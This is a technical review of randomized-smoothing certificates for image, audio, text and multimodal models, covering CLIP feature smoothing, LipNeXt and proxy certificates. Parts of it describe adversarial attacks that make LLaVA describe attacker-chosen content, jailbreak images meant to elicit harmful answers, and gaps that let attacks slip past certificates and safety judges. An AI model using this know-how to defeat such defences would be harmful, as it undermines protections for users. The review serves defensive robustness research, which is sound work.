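A label certificate applies to one list of classes, but $S(x)$ depends only on the image and the encoder, so a defender can reuse it when the class names change. The defender computes the new radius from $S(x)$, the clean vector and the new prototypes, without any noisy copies. Storing $S(x)$ and the clean vector takes a few kilobytes per image, compared with 205 MB for the cached copies.

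The certificate must assume, however, that the attack turns the vector towards the nearest class boundary. When prompts are similar, a very small turn can reach that boundary. If an image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with two prompts, and the prompts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, then $\gamma$ is 0.997. The example with an average cosine of 0.9 would get no label certificate. A vote over noisy copies could still certify the image, because their embeddings can all be far from the clean vector and still get the right label.

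A feature certificate can also hold while the label changes. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, more than enough to cross the boundary in this example. A protected feature is useful only if the system that receives it works correctly despite a change of that size.

### The module that steadies the features

Ordinary encoders give low values of $S$ because noise turns their vectors too far. Xia and colleagues therefore add a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster and leave the encoder frozen. It has two parts:

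- A denoiser in front of the encoder, a U-Net with about 10 million parameters. Its training objective combines pixel error with the cosine between the features of the denoised and the clean image.
- A mapper behind the encoder, a small network that corrects the features of denoised images. Its training pulls them towards the clean features, preserves their overall mean and spread, and keeps the correction close to zero when there is no noise.

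The module is also a wrapper, and its first half is denoised smoothing. The denoiser's objective is close to the Stab+MSE objective of Salman and colleagues but uses features instead of labels, so training needs no labels. Training needs gradients through the encoder, and the mapper has to sit between the encoder and whatever uses the encoder's output.

The denoiser raises certified accuracy more than the mapper does. With CLIP on ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 37.0% without the module, 42.9% with the mapper alone, 61.5% with the denoiser alone and 72.6% with both. The average radius within which CLIP's features stay protected rose from 0.10 to 0.46. For SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51.

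### Certified results

The ImageNet tests use only 2,500 test images and 50 of the 1,000 classes, so the scores can't be compared with those of diffusion smoothing. The classifier is a single layer with learned prototypes, trained on 5,000 labelled images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for certificates from the feature bound and from an ordinary vote, both with the added module at $\sigma = 0.5$.

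| Encoder and certificate | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, features | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, vote | 86.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2, features | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2, vote | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 67.6 |

The two certificates are about equal up to radius 0.75, and at radius 1.0 the vote is ahead by 3 to 4 points. The feature bound therefore has no clear advantage for a fixed list of classes.

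Xia and colleagues explain that labels are easier to certify than features because a vector can turn a long way without crossing a class boundary, but this can't be the whole explanation. Certifying a label at radius 1.0 requires $S$ to be at least 0.977 even with the widest possible margin. Fewer than 10% of CLIP's image vectors reached that value in the feature test, yet 50% of the labels are certified. This is probably because the label certificate applies to the output of the trained layer, which can discard the parts of the vector that noise disturbs most. If so, the certificate applies only to that trained classifier and doesn't carry over to new class names.

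The confidence level is also unclear. Xia and colleagues describe a lower confidence bound for the vote, but for their own method they describe only an average over 10,000 noisy copies. A strict certificate needs a lower bound on $S$ too. The simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts about 0.019 from the average at an error probability of 0.001. At $S = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this would reduce the radius by 0.21, although tighter bounds would reduce it by less when the cosines vary little.

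The other test uses the encoders, without a trained layer, to find the right caption for a photograph from the COCO data set. At $\sigma = 0.25$, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 45.2% of images at radius 0, 10.8% at 0.25 and 9.3% at 0.5. The scores are low because many captions are similar, which pushes $\gamma$ towards 1. Even 9.3% is surprisingly high, though, because when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the label radius can't exceed the radius within which the feature is protected. None of CLIP's ImageNet features were protected at radius 0.5 with this noise level. Unless COCO photographs give much steadier vectors, these figures don't seem to follow from the formula.

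### Attacks on features and on multimodal language models

Measured robustness is far higher than the certificates guarantee. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound guarantees protection for 0.8% of CLIP's features at radius 0.75, but 98% of the features stayed protected under an attack of length 2 that directly minimised the cosine, and 5.4% did under an attack of length 8.

The accuracy figures under attack are harder to interpret. At an attack length of 16, CLIP's accuracy was still 86.2%, although more than 99% of its attacked features had a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the clean ones. These attacks were designed to turn the features away from the clean ones in any direction, so an attack designed to change the label would be a better test of accuracy.

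Xia and colleagues also protect the image encoders of multimodal language models, which pass an image's features to a language model that describes the image or answers questions about it. These results are purely empirical because no theorem connects the cosine to the model's text output. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B under FOA-Attack, which tries to make the model describe or choose something the attacker specified. The figures are percentages, and "smoothed" includes the added module.

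| Task | Clean, original | Clean, smoothed | Attacked, original | Attacked, smoothed | Attacker's goal reached, original | Attacker's goal reached, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 10 classes | 92.4 | 92.4 | 3.8 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 0.2 |
| Captions | 92 | 92 | 1 | 65 | 94 | 6 |
| Science questions | 54 | 54 | 22 | 43 | 22 | 0 |

Two adversarially trained encoders, FARE and TeCoA, kept only 25% and 29% accuracy in the same classification test. The smoothed system averages just 8 noisy copies, which takes 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for a single copy.

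The certificates don't cover these attacks. The attacks change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, which can produce an $\ell_2$ length of about 24 on a 224 × 224 colour image, while the certified feature radii are below 1. The bound also applies to the exact average over all noise, not to an average of 8 copies.

Smoothing without the added module raised classification accuracy under attack from 3.8% to 70.4%, so noise alone disrupts most of these perturbations. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the module, but Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations. They don't describe averaging the gradients over many noise draws, which Choi and colleagues did when they attacked their own wrapper. An attack adapted to the smoothing might therefore do more damage. When the perturbation limit was 32 grey levels, the smoothed model's accuracy fell to 35.2%.

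### Certifying a change of meaning

The method in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does not use noise. The paper examines how much an object's shape, style or background can change before CLIP gives it another label. A pair of prompts describes the change, for example "A photo of gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza".

The two text vectors span a plane. The method splits the image vector $u$ into a part in that plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $u_\perp$ at right angles to it. It then rotates the part in the plane and leaves the remainder alone:

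$$u(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + u_\perp$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The angle $\varphi$ runs from its value for the actual image to its value for the target prompt, or for a reference photograph that shows the target property.

Along this arc, the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form $A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$, so the points where it equals zero have an exact formula. Sorting these points for all pairs of classes divides the arc into intervals, each with a constant label. For one photograph of gyoza, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then changed to "samosa". It did not change on the way to "on a plate".

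The result is exact for the arc, but the arc only approximates how real images change. To test the approximation, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images that gradually change in one property and fitted a second arc to their vectors. They then compared the share of each arc on which the label stays constant. For the colour of cars, the two shares differed by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 32.8 for *ExactLine*, an older method that blends two images pixel by pixel. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the difference was 26.8 points.

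Yang and colleagues write that their method is consistently better than *ExactLine* on real photographs, but the text-only version was slightly worse for aircraft backgrounds (14.9 against 13.0) and for style on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects (11.9 against 10.5). CLIP's similarity scores also helped to order the real photographs, which may favour a method based on the same scores. Several of the best results are differences of zero, which Yang and colleagues note can occur simply because the label never changes along the reference arc.

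The guarantee doesn't cover pixel attacks, because they can push the image vector in any direction, including off the arc. An extension allows the vector to lie up to a distance $\delta$ from the arc, to account for the mismatch between text and image vectors. It requires the score difference between the winning class and each rival to exceed $\delta$ times the distance between their text vectors. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25, $\delta$ would have to stay below 0.08. But the user has to choose $\delta$, and nothing in the method limits how far a small change in the pixels can move the vector.

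### Access to the model and what each certificate covers

| Method | Access to the model | What stays constant | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified incremental smoothing | Labels for noisy copies | Label of the smoothed classifier | Any pixel change within the $\ell_2$ radius |
| Cached embeddings | Image and text vectors | Label of the smoothed classifier | Any pixel change within the $\ell_2$ radius |
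| Normal approximation | Image and text vectors | Nothing proven | None |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | Image vectors, plus gradients to train the denoiser | Direction of the average image vector, within a bound, and the label if classes are prototypes | Any pixel change within the $\ell_2$ radius |
| Semantic certification | Image and text vectors | Label given to the image vector | Points on one arc in the embedding space |

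If a service returns only labels, the incremental version is the only one that works, provided that users can choose the class prompts. If the service also returns its vectors, a customer can use the cache or semantic certification without seeing any weights. The feature bound also needs only the vectors, but the module that makes it useful requires gradients. Protecting a multimodal language model this way also requires replacing the features that reach the language model, so Xia and colleagues tested only models with public weights.

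## What the certificates leave uncovered and what they cost

Certificates against pixel changes give an ℓ2 radius, usually between 0.25 and 3.0. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values moves each one by only about a third of a grey level out of 255. Computing the certificate for a single image can take several minutes on a graphics card.

### How much change a radius allows

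An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so an attacker who has to submit one can't change every value by a third of a level. Changing every value by one level has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Within a radius of 0.5, the attacker can change about 16,000 values by one level each, or 11% of the image. The same radius allows a much larger change per value on CIFAR-10, where images have only 3,072 values and the change is 2.3 levels each if spread evenly.

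Many everyday changes to an image are far larger than those the certificates cover. Brightening a 224 × 224 photograph by 5 grey levels has an ℓ2 length of 7.6. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and typically changes the values under it by 0.3 has a length of about 12. A slight rotation moves every edge, and if it typically changes values by 0.05, its length is about 19. A smoothed classifier may well recognise these images, but its certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Other smoothing methods can certify rotations by randomising the angle instead of the pixels, but this requires a separate certificate.

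Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit can change every value in an image by up to a fixed amount. An ℓ2 radius of $R$ covers such attacks only if that amount is at most $R/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. Covering changes of up to 4 grey levels on a 224 × 224 image takes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, almost twice the 3.2 that 10,000 unanimous votes certify at σ = 1.0. Using a different kind of noise doesn't solve this because, as Nirala and colleagues note, certificates for norms like ℓ∞ also shrink with $1/\sqrt{d}$ and are too small to be useful.

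### Where the noise enters

The certified radius applies to the values that receive the noise, which may not be the pixels of the original image. Suppose a system enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, then adds the noise. Each changed value appears 49 times, so squared distances grow by a factor of 49 and distances by a factor of 7. A radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image covers only about 0.07 on the original. Adding the noise before enlarging avoids this reduction, because the enlargement is then part of the base classifier.

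Nirala and colleagues measure CLIP's certified radius on images that CLIP has already preprocessed. They say that the radius on an original CIFAR-10 image is considerably smaller than the one they report. Preprocessing enlarges the image, which increases distances, and divides pixel values by about 0.27, which multiplies distances by another 3.7. Together, these two steps mean that a reported radius of 0.5 is only about 0.02 on the original image.

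The division also weakens the noise, so σ = 0.25 after preprocessing is only about 0.07 on ordinary pixel values. Nirala and colleagues found very limited robustness when they certified CLIP on ImageNet in the original image space. Enlargement can't explain that result, because preprocessing shrinks most ImageNet photographs.

The same ambiguity is worse in audio, where a system may normalise the volume and compute a spectrum before classifying. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds. At σ = 0.0025, both data sets had a median certified radius of 0.007996. This is the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at that σ, so we learn little about either classifier from it. Relative to the signal, the certified change was about one part in 16,000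 for the keywords and one in 35,000 for the environmental sounds. The longer clips have five times as many samples, so the same radius is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ relative to the signal.

Adding noise to the spectral features instead of the waveform raised certified accuracy on environmental sounds from 65.5% to 68.4% at σ = 0.02. But those certificates cover changes to the features, and their radius can't be converted into a radius for the recording. Park and colleagues recommend reporting where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, and what it does to the signal after adding noise. Image studies would benefit from reporting similar details whenever a model resizes or rescales its input.

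### The chance of a wrong certificate

With the usual α of 0.001, up to one certificate in a thousand may claim too large a radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that this risk makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies.

Each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, but a defender can make α much smaller with little loss of certified radius. At σ = 0.5 with 10,000 votes, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius from 1.60 to 1.50, and using 20,000 votes restores it. For an image with a 90% vote share, the radius falls only from 0.61 to 0.60. A defender should choose a small α if attackers can submit the same image repeatedly. Each attempt uses new noise, so after 1,000 attempts at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong certificate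 could be as high as 63%.

Taking more votes doesn't fix errors from computer arithmetic. The smoothing theorem assumes real numbers, so that any noisy copy of the attacked image could also have come from the clean one. But a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the possible results depend on the pixel value. The last digits of a noisy copy can therefore show which image it came from. A classifier that uses those digits can treat the clean and attacked images differently, however much their noise distributions overlap.

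In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023), Voráček and Hein built a classifier for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. An ordinary image classifier is unlikely to depend on floating-point rounding in this way, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any classifier. The remedy is to draw the noise from a fixed grid and add it without rounding error, so that nearby images have the same possible noisy copies. They report that their sound version is about as fast as the standard one and gives matching certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

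### A certificate without sampling

*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the top class's score exceeds another class's score by $m$, and this difference changes by at most $K$ times the distance the input moves. Then the other class can't overtake the top class within a radius of $m/K$. The certified radius is the smallest such value over all the other classes, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

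For an ordinary network, multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a $K$ so large that the radius is useless. *LipNeXt* therefore uses only operations that can't increase distances:

- Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the features.
- Shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions, in place of convolutions.
- Absolute values of some of the features, which make the network nonlinear.

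Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal. Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix at every step by an approximate rotation, computed from a few terms of a series, and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the data. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

The table compares their best ImageNet results with earlier smoothing results, in percent. They trained a separate network for each radius. Figures marked "at least" are certified accuracies at radius 0.5, used as lower bounds for radius 0.14 because certified accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks.

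| System | Clean | r = 0.14 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 | 41.0 | – | 22.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 57 | – | 37 |
| Diffusion smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | at least 71.1 | 0 |
| Diffusion smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | at least 67.8 | 54.3 |

At radius 1.0, *LipNeXt* certifies less than half as many images as diffusion smoothing. Some of that gap comes from BEiT-Large's extra training data, but the 2019 ResNet-50 also certifies more images than *LipNeXt*, with about one eightieth of the parameters. Doubling *LipNeXt* from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy at that radius by only 1.3 points.

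The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With extra training images from a diffusion model, *LipNeXt* reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 55.8% of test images at radius 0.42. Diffusion smoothing with an unchanged ViT certified 63.0% at the larger radius of 0.5.

A defender can't wrap *LipNeXt* around an existing classifier, since the guarantee comes from the architecture. It also isn't entirely free of rounding problems, because Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, and don't analyse how rounding affects the certified radius.

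### The time that voting takes

Published timings for diffusion smoothing differ by more than a factor of two, even for the same number of copies. The table compares them with timings for CLIP without a denoiser. The last column is based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

| System and source | Reported time | Time per copy | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
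| Diffusion smoothing, Lei and colleagues | 232 s for 10,000 | 23 ms | 39 min |
| Diffusion smoothing, Hussein and colleagues | 280 s for 10,000 | 28 ms | 47 min |
| Denoising and one classification, Zhang and colleagues | 564 s for 10,000 | 56 ms | 94 min |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Nirala and colleagues | 35 s for 100,000 | 0.35 ms | 35 s |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Nirala and colleagues | 147 s for 100,000 | 1.5 ms | 2.4 min |
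| CLIP ResNet-50x16, Nirala and colleagues | 579 s for 100,000 | 5.8 ms | 9.6 min |

The experiments used different graphics cards, and the CLIP timings come from an older consumer card, so the ratios are rough. But the denoiser clearly takes most of the time, so switching to a smaller classifier barely reduces the total. Stored embeddings don't reduce it for new images either.

The original ImageNet test of diffusion smoothing used 1,000 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each at each of three noise levels, so it required 30 million calls to the diffusion model. At the speeds in the table, that takes between 8 and 20 days on one card. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at a single noise level would take between 4 and 11 months. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images because certification takes so long. With so few images, differences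 of a few points between methods are often within the margin of error.

### Using fewer copies

The simplest saving is to cast fewer votes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate what this does to the average certified radius. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, $n$ copies keep a share of about

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

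where $z$ is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 95% for 10,000 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100. The estimate assumes that nearly all images have a vote share above 70%. In a test with a multimodal language model, 100 copies gave about half the average radius of 10,000, as the formula predicts.

With fewer noisy copies of each image, the certificates remain valid but cannot reach large radii. At σ = 0.5, 100 copies certify a radius of at most 0.75, even if every vote agrees, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero. Seferis and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls by only about 15% with 100 copies instead of 10,000, but this is an average over radii. A defender who needs a radius of 1.0 can use 1,000 copies, which can certify radii up to 1.23. Diffusion smoothing then takes roughly 20 to 60 seconds per image, instead of 4 to 9 minutes with 10,000 copies.

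### Calculating the votes instead of casting them

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a calculation:

1. Run the classifier once on the clean image and compute how its internal features change with each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores under noise.
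3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often each class comes first, and apply the usual radius formula.

Sampling from the Dirichlet distribution takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network. Certification took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, one network ran 494 times faster.

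The resulting radii don't appear to be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier. At σ = 0.5, ordinary voting with a classifier trained without noise certified only 0.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0. The reported figure for the new method, also with a classifier trained without noise, is 67.0%. If both figures describe the same type of network, the calculated votes are very different from the real ones. The likely cause is the linear approximation, which is accurate for small changes but not for noise as large as smoothing uses.

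The confidence bound covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution. A theorem by Lin and colleagues limits the error of step 3 when the scores vary little, but not the error of step 2. The normal approximation of CLIP's embeddings had a similar gap, although it started from real noisy copies. The method also needs the classifier's gradients and last-layer weights, so customers of a commercial service can't use it.

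### Guarantees on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the smoothing theorem but give up the guarantee for each image. Their proxy certificate is a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled clean images to set the threshold so that, in expectation, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their label.

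The threshold has to hold for attacked images, although the defender sets it on clean ones. The smoothing bound fills this gap. In one version, covering attacks of length 0.14 at σ = 0.5 means keeping the error rate on noisy clean images below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.027$$

The table shows their ImageNet results for a ResNet at that radius. The middle column gives the share of images that get a certificate, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

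| Method | Certified or approved | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy alone needs one pass instead of 1,950, which is the paper's largest speed-up. But finding the label still takes 50 passes, so the complete system is 39 times faster. A system that runs the proxy first and falls back on smoothing is only 2.4 times faster.

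The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if 56% pass the test, up to 9% of those approvals can be wrong. Ordinary smoothing has an error probability of 0.1% per image. Errors may also concentrate in one class or one kind of photograph. The guarantee assumes that the clean images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for images on which the proxy fails. It is better suited to a system that processes a steady stream of ordinary images than to one where a single error would be very serious.

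### Segmentation: one vote for every pixel

The theorem applies to any base classifier, including one that labels each pixel of an image, as in medical segmentation. Each noisy copy of the image then yields a vote for every pixel, so certifying all the pixels takes no more network passes than certifying one. But one unstable pixel would prevent a certificate for the whole segmentation. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Fischer, Baader and Vechev let the system abstain on individual pixels, which it tends to do at the edges of objects.

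The error probability also has to cover all pixels together. Dividing α = 0.001 among 50,176 pixels lowers the maximum certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.60 to 1.46 with 10,000 noisy copies, and from 0.75 to 0.49 with 100. Using fewer copies therefore reduces the maximum radius more here than in ordinary classification.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy et al., 2023) puts a diffusion model in front of segmentation networks for chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies. If the denoiser smooths away a small lesion in almost every noisy copy of an image, the votes agree, and the method certifies the wrong segmentation as stable.

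### Text: masks instead of Gaussian noise

Numerical noise can't be added to words, so denoised smoothing for text can instead mask most of the words at random and have a language model fill them in before classification. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues use the language model being defended both to fill in the words and to classify the text.

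The certificate limits the number of replaced words instead of an ℓ2 distance. Suppose a text has $L$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and an attacker replaces $d$. If a mask hides all the replaced words, the clean and attacked copies are identical. The attack can therefore change the share of votes for any label by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{L-d}{k}\Big/\binom{L}{k}$$

If a text has 100 words and each copy keeps 30 of them, replacing one word can shift at most 30% of the votes. A label with 90% of the votes would keep its majority after one replacement, but two replacements could shift 51% of the votes and overturn it. Keeping only 10 words per copy raises the limit to four replacements at the same vote share, but the language model then has to reconstruct 90 missing words and may produce a text with a different meaning. The formula also assumes that the attacker only replaces words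 and doesn't add or remove any.

### Generated answers

A multimodal language model can describe the same image in many ways, so counting identical answers is useless. Seferis and colleagues add a second model that sorts each answer into a category, so that the two models together form an ordinary classifier. The categories can be harmful and harmless, for example, or the actions a robot is permitted to take.

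The test used LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests and images of the kind attackers use to make a model comply. Gemma 2, another language model, classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. For one of the four requests shown in detail, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to noisy images, so there was no safe majority to certify. Without a denoiser, processing 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 cards, and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds.

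Seferis and colleagues prove that a judge with an error rate below 50% makes the certificate conservative if it errs equally often in both directions. But a safety judge may miss harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones. If it misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, then when it labels 52% of answers harmless, only about 47% are. Treating the judge as part of the base classifier is safer. The certificate then needs no assumption about the judge's errors, but it covers only the judge's verdict.

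Some answers can also be harmful even when the "harmless" verdict is certified. With a 90% vote share for "harmless", one in ten noisy copies of the image still produces an answer that the judge labels harmful. The certificate does not cover the model's answer to the original image, so the system has to return an answer from the harmless group.

For open-ended questions, Seferis and colleagues group answers with the same meaning by comparing each new answer with the earlier ones. This breaks a condition of the theorem, because the category of one copy depends on the other copies. A defender could fix this by choosing a reference answer from a first set of copies, then drawing new copies and counting how many answers match it.

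### Attacks on image and text together

These certificates cover attacks on the image only. Covering the text prompt as well requires noise on both inputs, for example Gaussian noise on the image and random masks on the text. If replacing $d$ words can shift at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes, the image radius that remains is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \Delta)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, the top answer has 90% of the votes, and each copy keeps 30 words of a 100-word prompt. The certified radius against an attack on the image alone is 0.64. If the attacker may also replace one word of the prompt, the radius falls to 0.13.

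Seferis and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the text's embedding vectors, which would give an ℓ2 radius for the text as well. But attackers change words, and replacing one word can move its embedding much further than the certified radius. As with enlarged images and audio features, the defender would still have to convert the radius into changes an attacker can make.
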